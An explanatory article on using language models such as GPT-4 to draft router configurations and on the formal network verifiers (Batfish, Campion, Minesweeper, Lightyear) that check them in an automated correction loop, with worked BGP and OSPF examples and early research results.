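# Language Models That Write Router Configurations and Formal Verifiers That Check Them

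## Router configurations, network verifiers and the correction loop

A router passes packets of data from one network link to another. Its configuration is a text file that sets which neighbouring routers it communicates with, which routes it accepts or announces, and which traffic it forwards. Network engineers have traditionally written these files by hand, but since 2023 researchers have also used large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, to draft them. The drafts contain many errors, so the researchers pair the model with a network verifier, a program that uses the configurations to compute how a network will behave and checks that behaviour against stated properties. Software sends each error back to the model, which writes a new draft.

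This resembles, on a small scale, guaranteed-safe AI, a proposal from AI safety research in which a verifier checks an AI system's output against a mathematical model of the world and a specification of what counts as safe. How close the resemblance is depends on what the network verifier computes and what a passed check rules out.

### What a router configuration contains

An autonomous system, or AS, is a numbered network under one administration. Routers inside it commonly run OSPF (Open Shortest Path First), which computes least-cost paths from the cost that the configuration assigns to each link. Between autonomous systems, routers run BGP (Border Gateway Protocol). A BGP router announces to its neighbours the blocks of addresses to which it will carry traffic. Each neighbour's local policy determines which announcements it accepts and which route it uses when several lead to the same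 block.

Such a block is called a prefix. The prefix 192.168.0.0/16 covers every address that shares its first 16 bits, so a larger number after the slash means a smaller block. When several prefixes cover the same address, routers follow the longest one. In an example from Cloudflare (2024), a route for 1.1.1.1/32, a single address, takes precedence over the company's own announcement of 1.1.1.0/24, which covers its public service at 1.1.1.1.

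Routers exchange routes in the control plane and use the results to forward packets in the data plane. A configuration addresses both, as in this invented extract in the style of Cisco's language. It belongs to a router in AS 64500 that has a customer network, AS 64501, as a neighbour.

```
interface GigabitEthernet0/1
 ip address 203.0.113.1 255.255.255.252
 ip access-group CUSTOMER-TRAFFIC in
!
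router ospf 1
 network 198.51.100.0 0.0.0.255 area 0
!
router bgp 64500
 neighbor 203.0.113.2 remote-as 64501
 neighbor 203.0.113.2 route-map FROM-CUSTOMER in
!
ip access-list extended CUSTOMER-TRAFFIC
 deny ip 10.0.0.0 0.255.255.255 any
 permit ip any any
!
ip prefix-list PRIVATE seq 5 permit 10.0.0.0/8 le 32
ip prefix-list PRIVATE seq 10 permit 172.16.0.0/12 le 32
ip prefix-list PRIVATE seq 15 permit 192.168.0.0/16 le 32
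!
route-map FROM-CUSTOMER deny 100
 match ip address prefix-list PRIVATE
!
route-map FROM-CUSTOMER permit 400
 set community 64500:30
 set local-preference 300
```

The first block gives a port its address and attaches an access list, an ordered list of rules that permit or drop packets according to their headers. This list drops packets whose source address begins with 10. The OSPF block enables the protocol on ports with addresses in 198.51.100.0/24. The BGP block names the neighbour and applies a route map to the routes it announces.

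A route map is an ordered list of clauses that permit, deny or alter route announcements. Clause 100 denies any route that matches the prefix list PRIVATE, a named set of prefixes reserved for internal use. The ending "le 32" extends each entry to every smaller block inside it, down to single addresses. Clause 400 has no condition, so it permits every route that reaches it. It also attaches a community (a numeric label that other policies can match) and sets the local preference (a number the AS uses to rank competing routes).

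The router checks the clauses in order and applies the first one that matches. Nokia's *Routing policies*, a vendor manual, describes a similar scheme, in which the router processes statements in sequence, a route must meet every condition in a statement to match it, and a default action covers routes that match none. In Cisco's language, the default is to deny. Because the first match applies, putting clause 400 before clause 100 would permit the private prefixes too, and the file would still be syntactically valid.

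### One wrong line

*A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* (Beckett, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) notes that real configurations run to thousands of such lines. Surveys of network outages rank configuration error as the largest contributor. Two incidents at Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic for other organisations, show the two directions in which a small edit can go wrong.

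*Cloudflare outage on June 21, 2022* (Strickx and Hartman, 2022) describes a change meant only to add informational communities to some announcements. On one class of router, the change also reordered the policy, placing the clauses that announced certain internal prefixes after a clause named REJECT-THE-REST. The routers withdrew those prefixes, and 19 data centres went offline. They made up 4% of Cloudflare's network, but the outage affected half of all requests. The withdrawal also cut off engineers' direct access to the affected sites, and full recovery took 75 minutes. Several engineers had reviewed the change beforehand, and the procedure included a dry run.

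The second exposed routes that should have stayed inside Cloudflare's network. Herdes and Strickx (2026), in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*, traced it to an automated edit that removed a prefix list from several outbound policies on a router in Miami. The affected clauses had accepted internal routes only if they were on that list. Without it, the only remaining condition was "internal", which matched every IPv6 prefix that Cloudflare redistributed across its backbone. For 25 minutes the router advertised other networks' routes to Cloudflare's peers and providers, and attracted traffic it was not meant to carry. Its firewall filters discarded about 12 gigabits per second of that traffic at the peak. It is easy to miss that deleting a condition widens a match when the edit looks like a clean-up.

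### How Batfish works

Batfish is an open-source verifier that looks for such errors before anyone loads the configuration onto a router. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (Fogel, Fung and colleagues, 2015) presented the first version. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes how the developers have since rewritten most of the tool, but the four-stage workflow remains.

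In the first stage, Batfish parses each file and translates it into a vendor-independent model. An OSPF cost of 500 on a port becomes the same kind of record whether the original line used Cisco's or Arista's syntax.

The second stage simulates the control plane. It needs one more input, the environment, which specifies which links are up and which routes the neighbouring networks announce. Batfish passes routes between the simulated routers and applies their policies, repeating until no routing table changes (a fixed point). It waits for the interior protocols to converge before running BGP, because BGP's route selection depends on interior metrics. It also rechecks whether each BGP session can form, because an access list may block the underlying connection.

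Some networks have more than one stable outcome. If two border routers each prefer the other's route, the outcome depends on which one first received the route from outside. Batfish restricts which routers exchange messages at the same moment and breaks ties by simulated arrival time, so that repeated runs give the same result. Its result for such a network is therefore one of several that the real routers could reach.

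Batfish uses the fixed point to derive the data plane, which consists of every router's forwarding table. It combines these tables with the access lists into a graph and computes which packets can travel from one point to another. It works with sets of packets, whereas ping and traceroute test one packet at a time. It starts with a set such as all TCP packets entering at one port, pushes the set along every edge of the graph, and keeps at each edge only the packets that the forwarding table or access list lets through. To save memory, Batfish encodes the sets as binary decision diagrams, a compact representation of yes-or-no functions over the bits of a packet header.

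In the last stage, Batfish answers queries and explains violations. Fogel and colleagues worked through a case based on a university network, in which one router connects directly to the prefix 10.0.0.0/24 and a second router deliberately discards traffic to it. Both announce the prefix internally at equal cost, so a third router splits its traffic between them, and some connections fail while others work. Batfish returns a counterexample consisting of a concrete packet from the third router, its two paths (one accepted, one dropped), and the routes it matched at each hop.

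Batfish's *Routing Protocol Sessions and Policies* lists queries that concern routing sessions rather than packets. These check whether two BGP neighbours have compatible settings, or whether an access list would block a correctly configured session. Brown and colleagues found such narrow queries valuable because they identify the fault directly. An engineer finds a missing route map much faster by searching for undefined route maps than by working backwards from a lost packet.

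All of these answers hold for Batfish's model of the router. It does not run the vendor's software, and the two can differ.

### Four kinds of check

When people say a configuration "passed verification", they may mean any of at least four checks, which support very different conclusions.

Parsing is the weakest check. Batfish's *Snapshot Input* gives each file a status of pass, fail or partially parsed. A pass means that the parser recognised the text, although the tool may ignore certain lines, according to the introductory guide to Batfish. A file can also parse and still apply an undefined route map. Brown and colleagues mention this as a case where vendors do not document what the router will do.

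Simulating one environment goes much further. A pass means that the property holds for every packet in the query, but only with these links and these outside announcements. In another example from Fogel and colleagues, a customer with two prefixes connects to two routers of its provider, and the second router's prefix list omits one of the prefixes. Nothing breaks while traffic for that prefix flows through the first router. If that router or its link to the customer fails, the customer loses all connectivity for that prefix. Batfish can find this error only if someone simulates the failure. Beckett and colleagues point out that each run explores at most one data plane. A network with 20 links has over a million combinations of working and failed links (2 to the power 20), before counting the announcements that neighbours might send.

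A third kind of check examines a single policy, apart from the network, against every route it could receive. Batfish's *Analyzing BGP Route Policies* shows how this differs from a test, using two border routers that should reject private prefixes from a customer. Both routers passed a test with the single route 10.0.0.0/24. A symbolic search, which treats the route as an unknown and looks for any value that breaks the rule, then found that the second router permitted 192.168.0.0/32. One of its prefix-list entries lacked a length clause, so it matched only the /16 block and not the smaller blocks inside it. Deleting "le 32" from the last PRIVATE entry in the extract above would create the same gap.

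An empty search result means that no route in the described set makes the policy violate the rule being checked. It doesn't show whether the configuration applies the policy to the right neighbour, and the search does not support every routing construct. Checking a policy also depends on complementary queries. The same walkthrough searches an outbound policy once for customer routes that it wrongly denies and once for other routes that it wrongly permits. A policy that denied everything would have passed the second search. Both searches exposed a mistyped community, 2:30 instead of 20:30.

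The last kind is proof over all failures and announcements. Beckett and colleagues built a tool for it, Minesweeper, which translates the configurations into a logical formula N whose solutions are the stable states of the network. The packet, the failure of each link and the outside announcements all appear in N as unknowns. For a desired property P, the tool hands a solver the formula

F = N ∧ ¬P

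in words, "the network is in a stable state and the property is false". If the solver finds a solution, it is a counterexample complete with the packet, the failed links and the announcements that cause the trouble. If no solution exists, then either every stable state satisfies P or the network has no stable state for the destination in question. The second possibility is easy to forget, and it means that a pass does not show that routing will settle.

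Minesweeper found 120 violations of four properties across 152 real networks of a large cloud provider. In one class of violation, an outside neighbour could hijack the routers' management addresses by sending particular announcements. A simulation would reveal this only if its author included those announcements. On synthetic networks with hundreds of routers, the tool proved rich properties in under five minutes.

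Formal verifiers can prove properties only of protocols and features that someone has encoded in logic. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026) cites a recent survey in which the reason network operators gave most often for not using such tools was missing support for the features they run.

### The correction loop as an algorithm

Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, set out the loop in the form that later work builds on. Its inputs are a description of the task in plain language, the network's topology in machine-readable form, a specification, a set of standing instructions about common mistakes, and a limit on attempts or time. The specification is the machine-checkable statement of what the network must and must not do. When the task is to translate a file from one vendor's language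 to another's, the original file serves as the specification. The steps, in the fullest version, are these:

1. Software sends the model the task, the topology and the standing instructions. The model returns a draft.
2. A syntax checker (Batfish's parser) reads the draft. If it finds an invalid line, software puts that line into a prompt, the model redrafts, and this step starts again.
3. A topology checker compares the addresses, neighbours and announced networks in the draft with the topology file. A mismatch goes back to the model, and the redraft returns to step 2.
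4. A semantic checker compares the draft's behaviour with the specification. A violation goes back as a concrete example, and the redraft again returns to step 2.
5. A draft that passes every check goes to a person as the result. If the loop reaches its limit first, the person receives the unfinished draft and writes the next correction by hand.

For a network of several routers, software then assembles the files and Batfish simulates the whole as a final step.

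The order matters because some errors prevent later checks. If the parser cannot read a route map, or the draft lacks a neighbour, the verifier cannot yet check which routes the policy permits. Returning to step 2 matters because a redraft can introduce errors. Mondal and colleagues saw GPT-4 repair a semantic error while adding a syntax error, and sometimes bring back errors that it had already fixed. Many attempts therefore do not indicate progress, and only the limit guarantees that the loop stops.

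Verifier output is often cryptic, so a small script uses templates to turn it into ordinary sentences. For a topology error, the script might write that an interface has the address 2.0.0.2 but should have 2.0.0.1. Semantic errors are harder to describe because a faulty route map may mishandle a large, irregular set of routes. Mondal and colleagues report one specific route from that set. This keeps the prompt short, but the model may fix only that route, leaving the verifier to find another in the next round.

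Any assurance about the final draft comes only from the checks. A better model may need fewer rounds of correction and less human help, but passing the checks still means the same thing. Replacing a symbolic search with a few test routes changes what a pass means, even if the model and prompts stay the same.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Computer scientists used this pattern of proposing and refuting before they applied it to language models, and they call it counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The aim is to find a candidate c, such as a route map, that meets a requirement φ(c, x) for every input x, such as a route announcement. Checking all inputs while constructing c is usually too hard, so the procedure keeps a finite set E of inputs and alternates between two programs. The generator produces a c that meets the requirement for every x in E. The checker then searches all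 inputs for an x for which c fails the requirement. If it finds none, c is correct. Otherwise, the procedure adds x to E and the generator tries again.

In the classical form, the generator is a solver that produces only candidates consistent with every stored counterexample, so a refuted candidate can never return. If there are finitely many candidates, the procedure must end, either with a correct one or with the finding that none exists. Both guarantees are lost when a language model replaces the solver, as the reappearing errors in GPT-4's drafts illustrate. But a language model can start from a request in English and write a whole file without a formal description of the space of candidates. It can also use feedback that is not strictly a counterexample, such as an invalid line or a missing neighbour.

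Protogeros and colleagues explicitly adopted the scheme with a language model as the generator, but their model extends a verifier's code instead of writing configurations. After every edit, their system re-runs all earlier cases so that a repair for one feature cannot break another unnoticed. Their checker compares the candidate with the routing state that Batfish or emulated routers compute in particular scenarios, and they state that a pass certifies only those scenarios. The configuration loop can give a broader guarantee when step 4 is a symbolic search or a proof, because the checker then covers inputs that nobody listed. When step 4 is a single simulation, the loop's guarantee is closer to that of their system than the word "verified" suggests.

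Researchers have tested the correction loop in several ways. The earliest demonstrations show that the loop can produce a configuration that passes, and which errors resist correction, but they cover too few tasks and runs to give a success rate. Systems that run the loop automatically can give one for the tasks and checks their builders chose. Benchmarks that grade a model's drafts without verifier feedback provide a baseline by measuring how often the model errs when nothing corrects it. Trials on emulated networks run real router software on virtual machines or containers, so they don't depend on a verifier's model of that software. Reports from operators describe use on working networks, under conditions that outsiders can seldom reproduce. A smaller body of work looks for configurations that passed but should not have, because the specification or the verifier's model was wrong or incomplete.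 Success rates can't show how common these are because they usually count them as successes.

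## First demonstrations with GPT-4 in 2023

A year before the first demonstrations, Ben Houidi and Rossi (2022), two researchers at Huawei in France, assessed whether language models could write network configurations. In *Neural language models for network configuration*, they reviewed models that wrote, checked or translated software and considered how much of that success would carry over to networks. They thought translating between vendors' languages was promising but error-prone, and they called generating new configurations a "moonshot".

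One obstacle was a shortage of training data. OpenAI had trained Codex, an earlier code-writing model, on 179 gigabytes of Python files, but the largest set of configurations that Ben Houidi and Rossi found in the networking literature had 240,000 lines from three autonomous systems. Another obstacle was reliability. If a model gets 99.9% of lines right, a network with 100,000 lines of configuration still has 100 errors, and people may find these harder to spot than their own. Ben Houidi and Rossi therefore considered extremely reliable verification a precondition for any serious progress.

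GPT-4 could draft configurations without special training, so the shortage of data mattered less than feared, but the drafts were still unreliable. Mondal and colleagues tested whether verifiers could take over most of the work of finding the errors and reporting them to the model.

### Verified prompt programming and leverage

The experiments took place in February and March 2023. Mondal and colleagues called their method verified prompt programming, and their hypothesis was that it would leave a person much less to do than correcting GPT-4 alone. To measure this they defined leverage as

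L = automated prompts / human prompts

An automated prompt is an error report that a script generates from a checker's output. A human prompt is a correction that a person writes when automated prompts fail. A leverage of 10 means that there were ten automated prompts for every human prompt.

The leverage ratio assumes that without the checkers, a person would have had to write every automated prompt. This overstates the work saved, because an engineer who saw a correction fail would probably not repeat it. Leverage also counts prompts that achieve nothing, so a loop that runs longer before asking for help gets a higher score. In their July 2023 preprint, Mondal and colleagues expected a future model with near-perfect drafts to have lower leverage, since there would be less to correct. Leverage therefore describes what the checkers add for a given model and person, not the quality of the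 configurations.

The loop was not yet automatic. Mondal and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's API, so they pasted each generated prompt into ChatGPT by hand. The checkers, the errors, and GPT-4's responses to them were all real. However, the researchers only described the complete system, COSYNTH, and did not build it, so they did not test whether software could run the whole loop unattended.

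### Translating a Cisco file for a Juniper router

The first task was to translate one Cisco configuration, taken from Batfish's published examples, into Juniper's language. It was short enough for GPT-4's input limit but used BGP, OSPF, prefix lists and route maps. Mondal and colleagues checked only what affects routing and forwarding, and ignored features such as time servers.

Batfish's parser checked the syntax, and Campion (Tang, Kakarla and colleagues, 2021) checked the semantics. Campion compares two router configurations that are meant to behave identically, part by part. For simple settings, such as OSPF costs and static routes, it looks for any difference in the values. For access lists and route maps, it has to compare behavior, because two vendors' versions can look quite different and still do the same thing. Campion pairs each path through one route map with each path through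 the other, and searches for a route that follows both paths but that the two maps treat differently. It then reports the affected prefixes and the lines responsible.

Tang and colleagues proved that if all corresponding parts are equivalent, the two routers behave identically, whatever routes arrive. A pass from Campion therefore covers far more than a simulation of one environment does. Campion can raise false alarms when two parts differ in a way that has no effect within the surrounding configuration, but this was rare in the team's tests.

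The script that wrote the prompts had a template for each of four kinds of error: invalid syntax, a part present in only one file, a differing number, and a differing policy. For a differing number, it might write that an OSPF link has a cost of 1 in the original and 0 in the translation. Mondal and colleagues listed eight errors that appeared at some point.

| Error in the translation | Kind | Fixed by a generated prompt? |
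|---|---|---|
| BGP neighbour lacks the local AS number | Syntax | Yes |
| Prefix list uses invalid syntax | Syntax | Yes |
| Routing policy missing or added for a BGP neighbour | Missing or extra part | Yes |
| OSPF link cost differs | Differing setting | Yes |
| OSPF passive-interface setting differs | Differing setting | Yes |
| Policy sets the wrong MED, a number that ranks links between two autonomous systems | Policy | Yes |
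| Prefix list matches different prefix lengths | Policy | No |
| Different routes enter BGP from other protocols | Policy | No |

In both failures, the Cisco file used a construct that Juniper's language handles differently, so GPT-4 could not repair the draft by copying a value from the error report.

The prefix-length error came from this line, shown without its optional sequence number:

```
ip prefix-list our-networks permit 1.2.3.0/24 ge 24
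```

On a /24 entry, "ge 24" (length 24 or greater) has the same effect as "le 32": the list also covers every smaller block inside. Juniper's prefix lists have no such ending. GPT-4 usually left it out, which produced a list that matched the /24 block alone. A route for 1.2.3.0/25 would then match in the original and not in the translation. When a prompt reported the difference, GPT-4 sometimes replied with this:

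```
prefix-list our-networks { 1.2.3.0/24-32; }
```

The intention is clear, but Juniper's language has no such notation, so the repair had turned a semantic error into a syntax error. The list of eight marks this as a problem that generated prompts did not fix, although, according to the preprint by Mondal and colleagues, GPT-4 eventually found a correct translation after a further report about the syntax.

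Human engineers make the same mistake. Tang and colleagues used Campion to compare a Cisco and a Juniper router that backed each other up in a university network. The Cisco prefix list covered two /16 blocks and everything inside them, but the Juniper list covered only the /16 blocks themselves. The discrepancy had existed for nearly three years, since at least July 2017, and the operators thought it highly unlikely that anyone would have found it by reading the files.

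The other persistent error concerned redistribution, the passing of routes from one protocol into another. A Cisco configuration uses a separate route map to decide which routes enter BGP from other protocols. Juniper configurations typically use BGP's import and export policies for this as well, so a policy written only for BGP routes can also let others through. Campion detected that the translation redistributed routes that the original did not. GPT-4 usually changed nothing in response to the generated prompt, but it fixed the policies once a person specifically asked it to add a "from bgp" condition in several places.

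In the run Mondal and colleagues reported, the translation took 2 human prompts and 20 automated ones, a leverage (the ratio of automated to human prompts) of 10. Some of the 20 dealt with syntax errors that GPT-4 had introduced while fixing something else. According to the preprint, neither Batfish nor Campion reported an error by the end.

### A no-transit policy on six routers

The second task was to write configurations for a whole network from a description. Mondal and colleagues used a star of six routers. R1, at the centre, was linked to a customer, and R2 to R6 were each linked to R1 and to an internet service provider (ISP). The network had to let the customer and the ISPs reach each other while following a no-transit policy, which meant that it could not carry traffic from one ISP to another.

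The researchers chose the mechanism themselves. R1 was to tag each route it received from R2 through R6 with a community value unique to the router that sent it. Before announcing routes to one of those routers, R1 was to drop any route tagged with another router's community. The researchers then gave GPT-4 a new prompt for each router, describing only that router's part.

A script generated the prose description of the topology, because people easily make mistakes when they write one themselves. The script also wrote the topology file for the topology checker. The checker reported errors such as an AS number of 3 where the file had 1, or an announced network with no direct link to the router. Batfish checked the semantics by searching each route map symbolically.

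Checking each route map separately makes sense only if the separate results add up to the policy for the whole network. The idea came from Tang, Beckett and colleagues (2022), in *LIGHTYEAR*, who built a verifier on this principle. Their example has one router facing ISP1 and another facing ISP2. Three conditions keep ISP1's routes away from ISP2. The first router must label every route from ISP1 with 100:1, the second must drop routes with that label before announcing to ISP2, and no policy anywhere else may remove the label. The third condition is easy to forget. For every route r inside the network, the conditions maintain the rule

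FromISP1(r) ⇒ 100:1 ∈ Comm(r)

Here Comm(r) is the set of communities on the route, and FromISP1 is a variable that exists only in the proof and records where the route came from. The user supplies the rule, and Lightyear generates a small check for each policy. The import policy at ISP1 must establish the rule, the export policy to ISP2 must block every route from ISP1 if the rule holds, and every other policy must preserve the rule. If every check passes, ISP2 receives no route from ISP1, whatever the neighbours announce and whichever links fail.

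Each check covers one policy, so the work grows in proportion to the network's size, and a failed check shows which policy is faulty. Tang and colleagues ran Lightyear for six months on a cloud provider's network with hundreds of routers.

Mondal and colleagues adopted the local checks but not the proof that together they guarantee the global policy. They checked that policy with the final Batfish simulation, which covered only one set of links and announcements. The missing proof probably matters little in this star network, because R1 both attaches the labels and filters on them, so no other router can strip a label before R1 filters on it. On a larger network, where one router labels routes and a distant one filters them, a simulation could easily miss a policy that removes the label from a few routes.

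### Standing instructions

GPT-4 repeated some mistakes so often that Mondal and colleagues began each session with instructions to prevent them. For example, GPT-4 tended to write commands for an engineer to type at the router, so they told it to produce a configuration file instead. It also put keywords such as "exit" and "configure terminal" in the wrong places, so they prohibited those keywords.

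The other two errors concerned communities. GPT-4 sometimes wrote "match community 100:1", which is invalid because a Cisco route map must refer to a community list that contains the value. It also wrote "set community 100:1" when the task was to add a community. A parser accepts that line because it is valid, but the line replaces every community already on the route unless it ends with the keyword "additive". According to the preprint, GPT-4 omitted the keyword even when the request used the word "add". In the star network, the omission would erase only communities that a route had on arrival. In a network where several routers add communities, it would break the third of Lightyear's conditions.

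These instructions and the generated prompts eliminated the common syntax errors. Writing the instructions was human work too, which leverage doesn't count.

A person still had to correct two errors. The command that applies a route map to a neighbour belongs inside the "router bgp" block, but GPT-4 sometimes put it outside. Batfish flagged the line, but its message did not give GPT-4 enough information to fix it. The second error was in the filter's logic.

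### Any label or all of them

The filter on R1's link to R2 had to stop routes that came from R3, R4, R5 or R6. GPT-4's filter had the following form, in which FROM-R3 stands for the community list that matches R3's label, and so on:

```
route-map TO-R2 deny 10
 match community FROM-R3
 match community FROM-R4
 match community FROM-R5
 match community FROM-R6
route-map TO-R2 permit 20
```

Suppose the ISP behind R3 announces a prefix. R3 passes the route to R1, which attaches R3's label. Before announcing the route to R2, R1 checks it against clause 10, which denies a route only if all the clause's conditions hold. The route has R3's label but not R4's, because it never passed through R4, so clause 10 does not apply. R1 moves on to clause 20, which has no conditions and permits everything. R2 receives the route and can announce it to its own ISP. That ISP can then send traffic through the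 network to the ISP behind R3, which the policy is meant to prevent.

If c3 to c6 stand for the presence of the four labels, GPT-4's filter denies a route when

c3 ∧ c4 ∧ c5 ∧ c6

and the policy requires it to deny a route when

c3 ∨ c4 ∨ c5 ∨ c6

R1 labels each route according to the one router that sent it, so a route would not normally have all four labels. The deny clause therefore blocks practically nothing. The correct version gives each label its own clause:

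```
route-map TO-R2 deny 10
 match community FROM-R3
route-map TO-R2 deny 20
 match community FROM-R4
route-map TO-R2 deny 30
 match community FROM-R5
route-map TO-R2 deny 40
 match community FROM-R6
route-map TO-R2 permit 50
```

The route from R3 now matches clause 10, and R1 drops it. A route from R5 does not match clause 10 or 20, and clause 30 denies it. The customer's routes have none of the labels, so they reach clause 50, which permits them.

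Batfish found the error when it checked whether the filter stopped every route with R3's label. Mondal and colleagues gave the resulting counterexample to GPT-4, but GPT-4 did not repair the filter. Several different edits can address a single counterexample, and not all of them are correct. For instance, deleting the last three conditions would stop R3's routes but let those from R4, R5 and R6 through. GPT-4 wrote the correct version only after a person told it to put each condition in a separate clause. According to the preprint, GPT-4 also failed to learn the difference between combined and separate conditions from an example in its standing instructions.

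As with the "from bgp" conditions, the person supplied the remedy here, whereas the automated prompts had described the symptom. So the two kinds of prompt that leverage compares are not really equivalent. The automated prompts spared the person many routine corrections, but the person still had to know both the network and the configuration language well enough to diagnose the remaining errors.

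People also confuse "any" with "all" when they configure routers. The same pair of university routers had a second discrepancy, in which the Cisco router rejected routes with either of two communities and the Juniper router rejected only routes with both. Tang and colleagues report that the operators confirmed this was also an error.

A real Cisco router might not have leaked the route from R3. Cisco's *Match and Set Clause Values* gives the rule used above, that a route must satisfy every match entry in a clause, but it documents a firewall product, and some engineers have seen routers behave differently. In *Route-maps & multiple match conditions*, a post to a mailing list for Cisco operators, Terry described entering a separate match line for each community. The router merged the lines into one, which then seemed to match a route with any of the communities. In *match multiple communities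 in route-map*, Blaszczyk (2009) advised an operator with the same problem to use a different construct that routers do not merge.

On such a router, GPT-4's filter might have worked as intended. Terry did not give a software version and the other exchange is from 2009, so neither is good evidence of what current routers do. Batfish's result may still have depended on its model of the router. The version with separate clauses avoids the problem because it blocks the route under both readings.

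### Why global counterexamples did not help

Mondal and colleagues had first tried giving GPT-4 the entire no-transit policy at once. It produced two designs, one that filtered routes by their AS path (the list of autonomous systems a route has crossed) and one that stopped R1 from announcing the ISPs' prefixes to the other routers. After correcting the syntax and topology errors, the researchers gave GPT-4 a counterexample of the kind Minesweeper produces, a packet that gets from one ISP to another, but GPT-4 kept switching between incorrect strategies.

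Such a packet proves that the policy fails somewhere, but it doesn't identify the faulty policy. In this star, the five BGP sessions between R1 and the other routers alone have 20 places where a policy could be wrong, because each session can have an import and an export policy at each end. The packet also doesn't show whether the current design needs a small repair or a replacement, which may be why GPT-4 kept changing designs.

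Tang and colleagues had already measured how little human engineers can learn from these counterexamples. They ran Minesweeper repeatedly on the two university route maps, each time excluding the counterexamples it had already found. It took seven counterexamples to cover every prefix range involved in the first discrepancy. When they changed one number in the Cisco file from 32 to 31, Minesweeper took 27 counterexamples to report that discrepancy at all.

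A local counterexample is much easier to act on. One generated prompt identified the route map (DROP_COMMUNITY), the routes it wrongly permitted (those with the community 100:1) and the required action (deny them). Mondal and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better with local counterexamples, though they were sometimes not enough, as with the filter on R2's link. They gave no counts for the two approaches, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

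The improvement also required more work from people. Before stating a local policy for each router, someone must work out how the routers will achieve the global policy together. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that this falls to the user, just as Lightyear's users have to supply its local rules. GPT-4 was therefore filling in a design that people had already chosen, having failed to find one itself.

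The reported run took 2 human prompts and 12 automated ones, a leverage of 6. With so few human prompts, one more would have reduced the leverage to 4, and the translation's from 10 to under 7. Each figure comes from a single run, and Mondal and colleagues warn that leverage can vary between runs of the same experiment because GPT-4's output varies. Two runs, one with a short file and the other with a simple star network that used only BGP, are too few to give a success rate. They show that GPT-4, with checkers and a knowledgeable person, could reach configurations that passed, which nobody had known beforehand. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 with newer models, so the errors it made in early 2023 don't show what current models get wrong.

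### NETBUDDY

In both of those tasks, the specification came from people or from an existing file. Wang, Scazzariello and colleagues (2023), in *Making Network Configuration Human Friendly*, had GPT-4 write the specification as well. In their system, NETBUDDY, GPT-4 first converts a request in English into a formal list of requirements: which hosts each switch must reach, which switches the traffic must pass through, and which it must avoid. The system then computes paths that meet these requirements, and finally turns the paths into commands for the devices.

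To test the first step, Wang and colleagues generated 802 formal requirements with Config2Spec, a tool that derives them from existing configurations. They had GPT-4 put the requirements into English using templates and then translate them back, and they compared the results with the originals. GPT-4 made no mistakes with fewer than 40 requirements in a prompt. With larger numbers, it sometimes omitted requirements or returned truncated answers. Splitting 360 requirements into 36 batches of ten restored full accuracy.

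Operators' own requests are much less regular than English written from templates, and GPT-4 made more mistakes as Wang and colleagues made the wording vaguer. It also missed contradictions that appear only when requirements are combined. For example, one request said that switch s2 could not reach host h2 but that s1 should reach h2 through s2, and GPT-4 translated it without reporting a conflict. A logic solver can detect that no network satisfies a set of requirements, but Wang and colleagues knew of no technique for checking that the formal version matches what the operator meant, so the operator has to read it.

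In the second step, GPT-4 could not work out the paths directly from the requirements, but it could write a Python program that did so once it had detailed instructions for the algorithm. When an operator later added a new type of requirement, GPT-4 extended the existing program instead of starting again.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the pipeline on two small networks. In one, GPT-4 generated forwarding rules for seven programmable switches that connected three hosts. The researchers loaded the rules into Kathará, a network emulator, and used ping and a packet-capture tool to check by hand whether the rules met the requirements.

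In the other demonstration, GPT-4 changed an existing BGP configuration. AS 100 bought connectivity from AS 20 and AS 30, and preferred AS 20 for traffic to AS 200. The request was "Use AS30 to reach AS200". GPT-4 sometimes solved this by taking the setting that lowered local preference off AS 30's routes and applying it to AS 20's, and sometimes by writing a new route map that raised the preference for AS 30. In some runs, the commands contained syntax errors but would otherwise have had the right effect.

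A parser can catch such errors automatically, and NETBUDDY's design includes a verifier after each step to return them to the model. In the prototype, Wang and colleagues instead checked the outputs and wrote the feedback themselves. They left the automated verifier and a full evaluation of GPT-4's BGP configurations to future work.

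## Systems that run the loop automatically

In their 2023 experiments, Mondal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 feedback by hand. Several groups have since built software that runs the model and the checker in turn, and most have reported how well the whole system performs. These results do not show how much the feedback contributes, because the systems also retrieve examples, split requests into steps or try many times. Measuring its contribution requires running the same model on the same tasks with and without the feedback.

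In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) ran the loop automatically to repair faulty router configurations. Both models they tested broke fewer things that had worked before when they had repeated access to Batfish, but only one repaired more of the damage, and only slightly more.

### What the systems use as a checker

In this literature, "verification" can mean checking a draft configuration with Batfish or Minesweeper, running it on an emulated network, or asking another language model to judge it.

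*Large Language Models for Zero Touch Network Configuration Management* (Lira, Caicedo and da Fonseca, 2024) presents LLM-NetCFG, a system that turns English requests into Cisco configurations. It runs Zephyr-7B, an open model small enough for an ordinary computer, so operators don't have to send their configurations to an outside company. Zephyr assigns each request to one of four classes (interfaces, routing, access lists or tunnels), rewrites it as a structured description, and then writes the configuration. A checker built on Batfish examines the draft and returns a report with suggestions, and the system adds this report to the next prompt.

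One example request was to let traffic from the local network behind Router3 reach the wider network. Zephyr's draft began with this line:

```
access-list 100 standard permit ip 172.16.1.0 0.0.0.255 any
```

Cisco's IOS software reserves the number 100 for "extended" access lists, which can match destinations as well as sources, so it does not accept "standard" with that number. Zephyr had already combined the type "standard" with the number 100 in the structured description, a mistake that a parser should catch.

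Lira and colleagues tested the system with 90 requests for a network of four routers. Their main figure, 92.2%, is the share of requests that Zephyr classified correctly. They don't report the share of configurations that were correct or the iteration limit. Misclassification can weaken the checking, because a misclassified request may get only a syntax check. Simple requests took one pass through the loop and five to seven minutes, while complex requests took several passes and more than ten minutes.

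The same team, Lira, Caicedo and Da Fonseca (2025), later published figures for the configurations themselves in *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*. They compared LLM-NetCFG with a new system, SLM_netconfig, on 99 requests. SLM_netconfig uses the same Zephyr model, trained further (fine-tuned) on examples of the task. Its syntax was fully valid in 57% of cases, against 42% for LLM-NetCFG.

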